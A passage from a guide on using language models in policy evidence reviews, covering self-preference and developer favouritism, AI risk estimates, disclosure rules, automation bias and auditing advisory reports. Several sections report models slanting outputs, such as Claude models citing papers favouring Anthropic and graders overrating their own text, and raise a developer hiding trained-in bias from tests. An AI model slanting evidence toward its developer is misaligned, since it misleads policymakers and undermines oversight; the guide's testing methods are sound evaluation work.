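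In a review of licensing, this preference could give a company whose staff polish every report with a model an advantage over a small charity that writes its reports without one. Judging every record against written criteria should limit the damage, as it should for models' shared preference for certain papers.

Using a different model probably wouldn't remove the preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model particularly favoured its own writing. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is small compared with the general preference for AI-written text. The order of the two texts often mattered more. In the runs that recorded it, order alone typically decided the choice for about 40% of the items, so a team that asks a model to compare studies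 should show each pair in both orders.

Models may favour their own output more when they grade answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own output too highly, and that GPT and Claude models also overrated output from their developer's other models. Llama and Mistral models did not show this preference for output from the same developer.

### Whether a model favours its developer

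Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this by varying which model they told a system it was. In one experiment, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot that a hospital was considering, on a seven-point scale. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-based chatbot an average of 4.77 and the Gemini-based one 4.61. When they told it that it was Gemini, the averages were 4.57 and 5.12, respectively. The order of the two chatbots reversed, although only the names in their descriptions had changed.

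Across 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20. Asking them to be neutral barely helped. But Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a chatbot that ran on Claude as safer than one that ran on Gemini, even when told its real name. These models are obsolete, but the experiment suggests that a test of a model in a consumer chatbot may not apply when a team's own software calls the same model, or vice versa. Teams can easily overlook that the chatbot usually receives an instruction stating its name and maker, while the model called by their software may not.

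The experiment closest to an evidence review is in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). A user with an interesting job has an offer of a duller but better-paid one, and asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of the answers from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model's summaries of that paper also favoured the new job more when the offer came from Anthropic, with an average score of 60 compared with 53, on a scale where 100 means firmly in favour of taking the new job.

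All the Claude models in this test favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the comparison probably makes Claude look worse than it should. Fable mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while the other models hardly ever did.

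The user in this experiment could have checked every citation and found a real paper with a defensible summary. They would have noticed the bias only by changing the company's name and asking again. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on policy questions, such as whether a model cites more evidence for licensing when its developer publicly supports licensing.

### Caution about AI

A model could also be too negative about AI, but the evidence on models' general attitudes to AI is mixed. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) compared people's and models' attitudes towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Trabelsi and colleagues summarise the result by saying that models were more positive than people.

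Models nonetheless give fairly high estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The mean and median of their answers were both about 10%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the mean 16%, so the models' median was higher than the researchers' but their mean was lower.

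The difference in spread is much clearer. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same share of the researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. A minister whose brief was based on the models' answers would read that the risk is about 10% and not learn that experts disagree widely. The models may partly be repeating published polls, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models also gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one, so a ministry that upgrades its model might get a higher risk estimate from the same evidence.

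High salary estimates and high risk estimates can come from the same tendency to treat AI as more important than the evidence shows. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested. If it is right, a review of licensing might exaggerate both what is lost by delaying AI products and the harm that a licence would prevent. These errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out, and the minister would hear too little about the possibility that the products make less difference than either side assumes. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether models lean for or against regulation when they review mixed evidence on AI, either.

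### The conflict-of-interest argument

If an employee of an AI company reviewed the evidence on licensing, the ministry would expect her to declare her employer. A language model arguably needs similar scrutiny, because its developer decides how to train it, and training affects which evidence the model selects and how it words a conclusion. The developer also has a stake in the policy, since a licence could delay its products or keep out its competitors. The team has to keep that stake in mind when appraising evidence on the newest systems, much of which the developer produces.

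Finally, the same models increasingly help do the research. Kauk used Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, data analysis and writing. Betley and colleagues used a Claude model to judge whether Claude and other models had disclosed their biases. Trabelsi's team used a Qwen model to sort the job titles, but also reran the analysis without Qwen's salary estimates and had a human expert check 200 of the labels. The expert accepted 190. Without checks like these, a single tendency in the models could affect a study, its summary and the review of that summary, and readers could mistake the resulting agreement for confirmation.

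This argument is a good reason to test the tool, but it doesn't show that any particular review is biased. Its weakest step is the assumption that the developer's interest shapes the model's behaviour. If commercial interest reliably shaped the models, Google's model should have favoured Google, but it did the opposite.

An accidental slant in an AI model misleads the minister just as a deliberate one would. The later commentary *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* notes that GPT-4 had the most positive attitude to AGI in the study by Bojic and colleagues, and that OpenAI's mission includes AGI as a goal, but it stresses that the study didn't demonstrate deliberate manipulation. That is a fair warning against accusing the company, but conflict-of-interest rules don't depend on bad intentions, so even an honest reviewer has to declare her shares.

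Deliberate bias can be harder to detect, because a developer, or someone else with access to training, could in principle make a model favour certain conclusions and hide this from simple tests. None of the studies above shows that anyone has done this, but the possibility is a reason not to let a single model carry out an entire review of rules for its own developer.

Another reply is that human experts on AI have stakes too. Some work for developers or take their money, and others have built careers on warning about the technology. This reply is strong if the alternative to the model is one human expert. The model even has an advantage in that case, because a team can run it 200 times and change one detail, which is impossible with a person. But people's interests and opinions vary, so a group of experts is more likely to include someone who objects, while a popular model brings the same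 tendencies to every ministry that uses it.

The team could also compare models from several developers. This is a good way to detect favouritism towards one company, and would probably have exposed Claude's selective citations in the job-offer test. However, it is unlikely to reveal tendencies that the models share. All 11 models in the study by Trabelsi and colleagues overestimated AI salaries and degrees by more than the alternatives, so checking one model's answers against another's would have seemed to confirm the error.

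It is therefore reasonable to use a language model to review evidence on AI when a person can check its work against the source, such as when it copies figures. Using one to draw overall conclusions from the evidence is questionable unless the team has tested how it treats AI compared with other subjects.

### A substitution check

The team could do this by adapting the title swap from the salary study. They replace AI with another technology in the evidence table, keep every number the same, and check whether the model's conclusion changes. The results in the following example are invented.

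The team uses the invented pilot of customer-service chatbots. In it, the licensed products had half as many logged incidents as the others but just as many complaints, and took four months longer to reach the market. The team makes three copies of the table, one about home medical monitors, one about delivery drones, and one about "product type K", a made-up label. Lehr and colleagues used a similar method when they told each model that it was Kingo, an AI system that doesn't exist.

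Besides replacing the word "AI", the team removes study titles, company names and terms such as "training data" that would reveal the subject. It turns off web search and starts every run in a new session. Each time, it asks whether the evidence supports requiring a licence for these products and allows three answers: "yes", "no" and "unclear". It decides in advance that the main comparison will be between chatbots and product type K.

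| Product in the table | "Yes" answers in 50 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbots | 18 | 36% |
| Delivery drones | 29 | 58% |
| Home medical monitors | 33 | 66% |
| Product type K | 30 | 60% |

The gap between chatbots and product type K is 24 percentage points. Its 95% interval, calculated as in the paired-brief test, is roughly 5 to 43 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the true gap could be small. The differences among the other three products could easily be due to chance. In this example, the model needs more evidence to support licensing AI than to support licensing anything else. A gap in the other direction would suggest that it is especially cautious about AI.

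There might be a good reason for the model's answers to differ for chatbots. For example, they may reflect the fact that companies often update chatbots, so a licence granted at release is soon a poor guide to the product in use. The team should read the model's explanations and, if this reason keeps appearing, add a line to all four tables stating that the makers update the product every month. If support for licensing product type K then falls to about the level for chatbots, the updates explain the gap. If the gap remains, the label itself is probably affecting the answer, and a person should write the conclusion.

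The result of the check also depends on which substitutes are used. A model that favors all new technology would treat drones and chatbots alike and pass. Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI degrees with other computing degrees to separate a preference for AI from a preference for high technology. To detect the broader preference, a team would need to add an older technology, such as gas boilers.

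The team can run the same check on developers by putting one company's name on another company's study. The model should describe the results the same way under either name. If it doesn't, the easiest remedy is to hide the names. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents chose the best of four answers labelled with the names of different models, although a single model had written all four. The agents favoured some names over others. Telling them to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment stopped this in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex, while telling them to load only the questions and answers stopped it in both. A review team can likewise delete the developer column before the model drafts anything, and have a person consider who ran each study.

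Some evidence, such as a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, has no equivalent for another technology such as boilers. The team has to leave such rows out of the check, and a person has to judge what they add to the case for licensing. The check also starts from a finished table, so it can't show whether the model's search for studies was biased in favour of AI.

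## Who checks, what is disclosed and who is independent

By now the licensing review depends on dozens of checks, and someone has to be responsible for them. In late 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, agreed on common rules for this. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules and endorses the aims of RAISE, the recommendations Cochrane used to score otto-SR.

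### What the joint rules require

Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They can use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. Flemyng and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that depends on who will use the review, how much error it can tolerate and what precautions are available. For example, if one person screens abstracts for a rapid review, adding a model as a second screener could recover some of the studies that person misses. Replacing the second person in a full review with the same model would need much stronger evidence.

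RAISE explains how to provide that evidence. Thomas and Hair presented the current guidance to the US National Academies in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The first version appeared in 2024. The team expanded it to three papers in 2025 and has revised it twice since. Under the guidance, reviewers examine a tool's purpose, the data behind it, its test results, its usability, and its terms and documentation before deciding whether to use it, use it with precautions, or not use it.

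Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* lists reasons not to proceed with a tool, including test results that come only from the developer, no way to audit the output, and terms that let the company train its models on uploaded material without an opt-out. A ministry with a confidential draft law should check the terms before uploading it. Under RAISE, every tool based on a language model currently needs either verification or validation as a precaution. In verification, people check the output itself, for instance by reading every sentence a model drafted. In validation, the team tests the tool on part of its own review and, if the results are good enough, relies on it for the rest.

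The precaution depends on the task. The table follows *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, Nested Knowledge's summary of the April 2026 version of RAISE. Nested Knowledge sells review software and has no formal connection with RAISE.

| Task | Position on language models |
|---|---|
| Searching | For scoping, or in addition to a conventional search |
| Screening | After validation within the review |
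| Extracting data | With human review and a test on the review's own subject |
| Judging risk of bias | In addition to human judgement, after validation |
| Summarising findings across studies | Not recommended |
| Pooling results across studies | Not acceptable |

Ministries probably most want a model for the fifth task, synthesis. The objection is that synthesis involves considering whether studies can validly be combined and whether a different analysis would give the same answer, which a model doesn't do when it only summarises. Current models can consider both questions if a team asks them to, so this objection may be too strict. But all seven systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested overstated their evidence, so caution is still justified.

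Authors must report any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is. They give the tool's name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations, their justification for using it, and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they also publish prompts and outputs. According to *ReviewPilot* (2026), authors following PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, should also report how many records the tool excluded and how many a person excluded.

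Authors generally don't have to report AI use that only improves spelling, grammar or the structure of the manuscript. This exemption is reasonable for punctuation, but it can let edits that bias the framing go unreported. Moving the costs of licensing ahead of the benefits is a change to structure, and replacing "may have reduced" with "reduced" can look like a grammar correction. A ministry should therefore ask for disclosure of any AI editing of the conclusions or the brief.

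### What the rules leave open

The rules set no minimum accuracy for tools. Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers have no agreed standard for "good enough", and describes the limits that Cochrane set for its trial of AI tools, which covers roughly 15 review updates. Cochrane drops a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 95%. For data extraction, it drops a tool if more than 3% of items have major errors, and the target is 2%. In the trial by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, human-only extraction had major errors in 2.7% of items, which is within Cochrane's 3% limit but misses its 2% target.

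Validation within a single review can also provide very little evidence when there are few relevant studies. If only ten studies on licensing exist and the tool keeps all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 69% to 100%. A team in this position should have people verify the screening, or test the tool on a larger set of studies from a related subject, though the match will be imperfect.

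The position statement binds only people who write reviews for the four organisations, although the headline of JBI's announcement, *Global evidence leaders mandate responsible AI use*, sounds broader. Some health agencies have similar policies, and *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* mentions statements from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and Canada's Drug Agency. None of these binds a think tank, a consultancy or a government analyst writing about AI policy, but a commissioner can put the same requirements in the contract. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz train reviewers with a case close to the ministry's, a review for national policy under heavy time pressure.

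The people who write the rules are also a small group. Nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE, as Flemyng and colleagues declare, so the endorsement isn't an independent assessment. According to a biography published by the National Academies, one of RAISE's leaders also designed EPPI-Reviewer, a program for managing reviews. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a specialised field, and here the people concerned have disclosed them.

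### People as checkers

The four organisations also require human oversight, which protects a review only if the person looks for errors. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. The clearest experiments on this come from medical diagnosis, where a doctor judges a case while seeing a machine's suggestion, much as a reviewer checks an extraction table that a model has filled in.

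*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and chosen the error rate, so the drop doesn't predict what would happen with a real product. But a reviewer who finds the first ten rows of a table correct has a similar reason to trust the rows that follow.

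People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

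Evidence from research work itself is weaker because it relies on what people say they do. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a literature-review tool that stops at set points until the user approves the result. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 participants reported high trust in unchecked AI summaries. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more. This makes sense, since checking uses up the time that the tool saves. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one in a submission. A required approval step therefore shows only that someone approved the result, and the team needs other evidence that they checked it.

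Warnings about particular items can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT recommendations, half of them with planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which of the two signals helped. In a review, a traffic light on each row of the extraction table would at least direct the checker's attention, as long as the checker doesn't skip rows because they are green.

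It probably also matters whether people or the model go first. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted every comparison, a model then checked the entries against the papers, and a person settled the disagreements. The researchers chose this order to avoid automation bias but didn't test it against the reverse. Starting with people saves less time than starting with the model, so a team might reserve this approach for the results that support the main conclusion. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) similarly suggested checking the critical references themselves and leaving the others to AI.

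A team can also measure how well its own checkers work by planting errors, as the researchers did. Suppose it puts 20 false entries into a copy of the extraction table, and the checker finds 14 of them along with 21 genuine errors. She has caught 70% of the planted errors. If the genuine ones are as hard to find, there were probably about 30 of them (21/0.7), and about nine remain. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 25. A commissioner still learns more from it than from a statement that "a human reviewed all outputs". The team has to keep a list of the planted errors so that none reaches the minister.

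### Models as checkers

If people miss errors because they get tired or trust the first draft, a second model looks attractive as a checker, but how much it adds depends on whether the two models miss the same things. Suppose two screeners each miss 5% of the relevant studies, and the team keeps every study that either one selects. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of the studies (0.05 × 0.05). If 60% of each screener's misses are shared, both miss 3% (0.6 × 0.05). In the earlier search with 200 relevant studies, the team would lose half a study on average in the first case and six in the second, although each screener's own miss rate is the same in both.

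*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tests how much AI reviewers overlap in the errors they catch. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93, so using several systems is worthwhile. All of them missed the same seven errors, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. A policy brief that leaves out an unwelcome finding has the same kind of flaw, so approval from a panel of models offers little reassurance that nothing is missing. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging too much.

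Models and people also share some errors, because some records are hard to judge. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* examined one AI platform's errors in a review of vaccine costs. Human reviewers had disagreed with each other on 20.7% of the abstracts that the platform misjudged, but on 61.0% of the data items that it got wrong. A person's second opinion may therefore help more in screening than in extraction, where a confusing table can mislead both models and people. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) found that models can also help by flagging relevant studies that people had wrongly excluded.

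Combining screeners also creates work. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* found 66 combinations of models, or of models and people, that kept every relevant record in the development data. The most precise of them kept about six irrelevant records for each relevant one on realistic search results. That is manageable for a review with 50 relevant studies (about 300 irrelevant records), but the models were old and the other combinations were less precise.

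Models have done better in recent tests of checking someone else's work, though the tests are hard to compare. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) gave a model a human extraction table with deliberate errors. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved all 40 cells that the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns, and cited page numbers in support. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), newer model auditors found every planted miscitation and every claim that the researchers had stretched beyond its evidence. They raised two false alarms across three repetitions, but the test was small and run by the system's own developers. Review teams will probably get more reliable checks by giving the model a narrow task, such as comparing one claim with one source, than by asking it whether a whole table is correct.

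Adding more checkers, human or AI, doesn't help if each leaves the checking to the others, as may have happened with the references in the South African draft. If a review uses several agents, one should be explicitly assigned to check the work, and a named person should be responsible for the result.

### How the advisory bodies compare

A minister can't repeat these checks for a long international report, so she has to judge the body that wrote it. The IPCC, which assesses climate research, is the usual model for such bodies, but the UN Panel on AI works very differently. The table draws on Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* and on *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026).

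| | IPCC | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the procedures | A plenary of member governments | The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Time for a full assessment | Six to seven years | One year |
| Government approval of the text | Line by line, for the policymakers' summary | Unclear |
| Members' interests | Confidential declarations, reviewed by a standing committee | No individual declarations in the Preliminary Report |
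| Disagreement | Authors and governments negotiate an agreed summary | A general note that members don't endorse every point |

Governments wanted the UN Panel to be independent of states, companies and the UN itself. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. The Panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, with less scientific scrutiny. Ministers are more likely to read a short brief than a full report, so the briefs need clear labels showing how much scrutiny they received.

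Tucker and colleagues argue that the Preliminary Report doesn't establish the Panel's independence. The report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. It also doesn't explain how the Panel chose its priorities or reached conclusions when members disagreed. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They want published declarations from each member, a conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from decisions, pooled funding, and records of how the Panel handled evidence and comments.

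The Panel's critics have a strong case that it reports too little about dissent. Its mandate includes documenting disagreement, but its report says only that "no member endorses every point". That would be true whether each of the 40 members disliked one example or 19 of them rejected the main conclusion, and a minister considering a licence needs to know which. The critics are also right that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies on developer-produced evidence for many of its claims about capabilities. The Panel could address this by marking such evidence and stating which conclusions depend on it, as the licensing team does in its extraction table.

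Their complaint that the report favours frontier AI over existing harms is harder to assess. Any order of priorities will disappoint someone, and the lack of an explanation for the order is a more serious fault than the order itself. The Panel can also reasonably cite lack of time, since it had about three months and had to write its own rules. The IPCC is an imperfect standard because its declarations of interest are confidential. The public disclosure that the critics want is closer to the practice of the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database. The critics disclose that one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

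The *International AI Safety Report* raises a different question about interests, because its listed reviewers include companies whose products it assesses. The list shows who could comment, but readers would need the comments and the writers' replies to see whether a company had softened a finding. Publishing both would help readers of any of these reports, particularly the two on AI, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

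When a report from one of these bodies doesn't mention AI assistance, readers shouldn't assume there was none, because its writers may have thought the assistance too minor to mention. Each body could settle the matter with one sentence in its methods saying whether anyone used AI, even if nobody did. For the IPCC, even agreeing on a rule is difficult. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) points out that any comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of the IPCC's member governments.

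### Rival assessments made with AI

Buck and colleagues, who all work on the IPCC's current assessment, describe four possible futures for it. In one, people trust AI summaries more than human ones, and groups with an agenda use AI to produce "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same literature. These groups could publish their versions while a draft is under review and then accuse the IPCC of ignoring better evidence. Governments and the public could pick whichever version suited them. The paper presents this scenario as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

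The UN Panel is probably easier to challenge this way than the IPCC. The IPCC's last assessment took more than 700 authors and about eight years, and governments approved its summary. The Panel has fewer people, less time and no settled procedure. The experiments on p-hacking also suggest that a company opposed to licensing could have a model review the literature 50 times, with small changes to the inclusion rules, and publish the version showing the least benefit from licensing. Every citation in that version might still be real, and every study relevant.

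A rival assessment can also be right. An outside group with a good model might find Chinese studies that the Panel had missed, or notice that a conclusion rests on one company's benchmark. It would be equally careless to dismiss or accept its assessment because a model wrote it. The minister's staff should start by comparing the lists of included studies, because a disagreement about which evidence counts is easier to resolve than one about wording. They should then ask the group for its protocol, the number of discarded runs, the funder and the model, as they would ask their own contractor. If the group won't say how many versions it produced, the staff can follow up the studies it lists but give its conclusion little weight.

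Buck and colleagues consider having the IPCC produce its own AI version of each chapter, so that authors can explain where they disagree with it. This could expose real omissions, but it would add to the work of people who already have too much to read. It could also make the model's answer the default that experts have to argue against, which increases the risk of automation bias. An advisory body could avoid some of this by having authors write their conclusions before they see the AI version.

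### When disclosure penalises honesty

Strict disclosure lets readers judge a review and lets other teams repeat it. The objection is that it can punish the teams that comply. For example, *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* openly reports that a model did the first extraction and that human checking led to changes for 43 of 76 publications. The changes were minor, mostly to make descriptions consistent or calculate figures that the papers didn't give. But a critic could write that "AI got 57% of the studies wrong", while a team that used the same tool and didn't disclose it would escape criticism.

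In another scenario, Buck and colleagues imagine a more severe version of this, where public hostility makes any association with AI damaging and critics use detection software to discredit reports. They also warn that restrictions could fall hardest on researchers who don't work in their first language, citing a survey in which non-native speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English and 51% more to write them. The scenario isn't evidence that disclosure already has these effects, but researchers who expect them have an incentive to hide AI use. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, they are better off hiding it unless the penalty for doing so is more than 20 times the harm they would suffer from disclosing it.

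Harsher penalties could encourage contractors to disclose AI use, but a commissioner can more easily make disclosure less damaging to them. The ministry can require the same form from every contractor, with a line for each step of the review and "no AI used" as an option, so that filling it in doesn't single anyone out. The form can leave out spelling and translation of the contractor's own notes, and focus on searching, selection, extraction, appraisal and the wording of conclusions. The ministry should also ask human-only teams how many entries their checkers changed. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether 43 corrected publications out of 76 is worse than usual, and a team that counted its corrections looks less careful than one that didn't.

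## Auditing a finished report: two claims traced to their sources

The minister will also read reports on AI that her ministry didn't commission, and she can't make their writers fill in a disclosure form. In one day, an official can still check the most important claims using only the report, its reference list and a search engine.

### A one-day procedure

The official starts from the recommendations and lists each factual claim that, if false, would change a recommendation. Some bodies, including the UN Panel, don't make formal recommendations. In their reports, she looks for sentences that say what governments need or that draw a conclusion with "therefore", and lists the claims that support them.

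One person can probably trace about ten claims in a day. The times below are rough estimates for that number.

| Step | Time | What the official writes down |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | 1 hour | The exact wording, the page and the recommendation that depends on it |
| Trace each claim to its source | 2½ hours | The reference, and the passage or table that contains the finding |
| Compare scope and certainty | 1½ hours | What the researchers studied and how sure they were, next to the report's wording |
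| Look for missing studies | 2 hours | Contrary or independent evidence, with its date |
| Record who produced the evidence | ½ hour | Employer, funder and any product at stake |
| Reach a verdict | ½ hour | Sound, sound if narrowed, unsupported, or impossible to check |

The quickest way to find missing studies is to look up later papers that cite the source, since critics usually cite the work they criticise. The dates matter because a study that appeared after the report can't count against the report's writers, although it may change what the minister should believe now. Auditors still need to check that every reference exists, which software can mostly do.

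### The 60% saving in literature screening

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in the executive summary of its Preliminary Report that using AI to screen literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some research settings. The summary gives no reference, so the official has to find the claim again in the body of the report. This is harder for readers who know neither English nor French. According to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a critical blog post from July 2026, the summary came out in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French.

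The body of the report repeats the figure in slightly stronger terms ("can cut") and cites one study from the *Journal of Dentistry*. In *Assessing the article screening efficiency of artificial intelligence for Systematic Reviews*, Chan, Abad and colleagues (2024) searched PubMed and Web of Science for articles on six topics in periodontics, the treatment of gum disease. They screened the results with ASReview, a program for priority screening, which puts the most promising articles at the top of the list. On average, all the relevant articles were in the first 39.8% of the list, so the saving is the remaining 60.2%.

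By this measure the tool missed nothing, because the researchers counted up to the last relevant article, which they could identify only in hindsight. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records and the last relevant one is the 398th that the reviewer reads. If she stops there, she saves 60% of the work, but she doesn't know that no relevant records remain. To make sure, she would have to read the other 602, and then she would save no work.

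The official should then find *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026), published in May, two months before the Panel's report. *When to stop reviewing* cites the dentistry study and tests the same program, using 35,000 simulated screenings of the records from five finished reviews, four in medicine and one in computer science. To find every relevant study, a reviewer had to read an average of 2.9% of the records in one review and 76.9% in another. The mean across the five is about 35%, which would save 65% of the reading, so the Panel's figure is a reasonable average for an ideal stopping point. But a team that always stopped at 40% would, on average, have stopped too early in two of the five reviews.

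Kempny and colleagues tested three stopping rules and found none of them reliable. They call it "quite questionable" whether reviewers can achieve the savings reported in studies like the dentistry one. They also describe a real review of organised crime in which the team stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, having read about 2,900 of 35,353. The team later checked reference lists and found further relevant studies among the records it had skipped. The statistical stopping rule described earlier, which does control the risk of missing studies, saved only 17% on average.

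In both passages, the Panel also wrongly uses the figure as an example of what AI agents can do, and the summary then concludes that "AI agents therefore carry significant implications across all industries". The Panel defines an agent as a system that can plan and act autonomously towards a goal. ASReview does not fit this definition, because it only reorders a list and a person decides on each record.

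The Panel was right to hedge its claim with "may have", "roughly" and "some research settings", and the body of its report adds that such gains depend on task design, benchmarking and human oversight. The dentistry study's abstract is less carefully worded. It ends by saying that ASReview could save about 60% of the time and effort of screening, without mentioning gum disease. The Panel could also have made a stronger case with newer evidence. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* estimates a saving of about 80% for review updates in which the model kept every study that ended up in the review. A language model that accepts or rejects each record doesn't need a stopping rule, although it can still reject relevant studies.

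The verdict is "sound if narrowed". A more accurate sentence would be: "In tests on six dental topics, a ranking tool put all the relevant articles in the first 40% of the list on average, but reviewers would not have known when to stop." The difference hardly matters for a law on AI but matters a great deal to a ministry deciding how many people to assign to its next review.

### The cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos

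The other claim has more influence on policy. In a two-page box on "dangerous cybercapabilities", the Panel describes how advanced models found many unknown flaws in widely used software within weeks. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Panel then asks who should have access to such models, which is close to the minister's question about licensing.

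The blogger at flyingpenguin argues that the box relies entirely on three sources with a stake in the subject: two Anthropic pages and a post from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which the blogger counts as a Glasswing participant. The reference list partly confirms this. The box cites Anthropic's Glasswing announcement, Mozilla's post, and another source for a sentence on biological and other threats. The report cites the second Anthropic page elsewhere, but not in the box.

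Four of the box's five examples have no reference, so in one respect the sourcing is worse than the blogger suggests. Two of those four, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, match details in Anthropic's launch post. Readers of the box can't tell that the source is Anthropic, the model's developer.

The Panel's example with a reference is Firefox, where it describes a "1,000% surge" in the monthly discovery of vulnerabilities, from roughly 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. That is a rise of between 1,310% and 2,015%, so the Panel's percentage is too low. The Panel also gives AI too much of the credit. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), Mozilla attributed 271 of the 423 to AI. The other 152 are still about seven times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5,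 so AI discoveries alone don't explain the rise. The figures also count fixes rather than discoveries, and fixes can bunch together when a new version comes out.

Mozilla is a better source than the criticism implies. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers complain that false bug reports written by AI are easy to produce and slow to check. Mozilla has to repair every genuine flaw, so it has a reason not to count false ones. The Panel should still have mentioned Mozilla's early access to the model as an interest.

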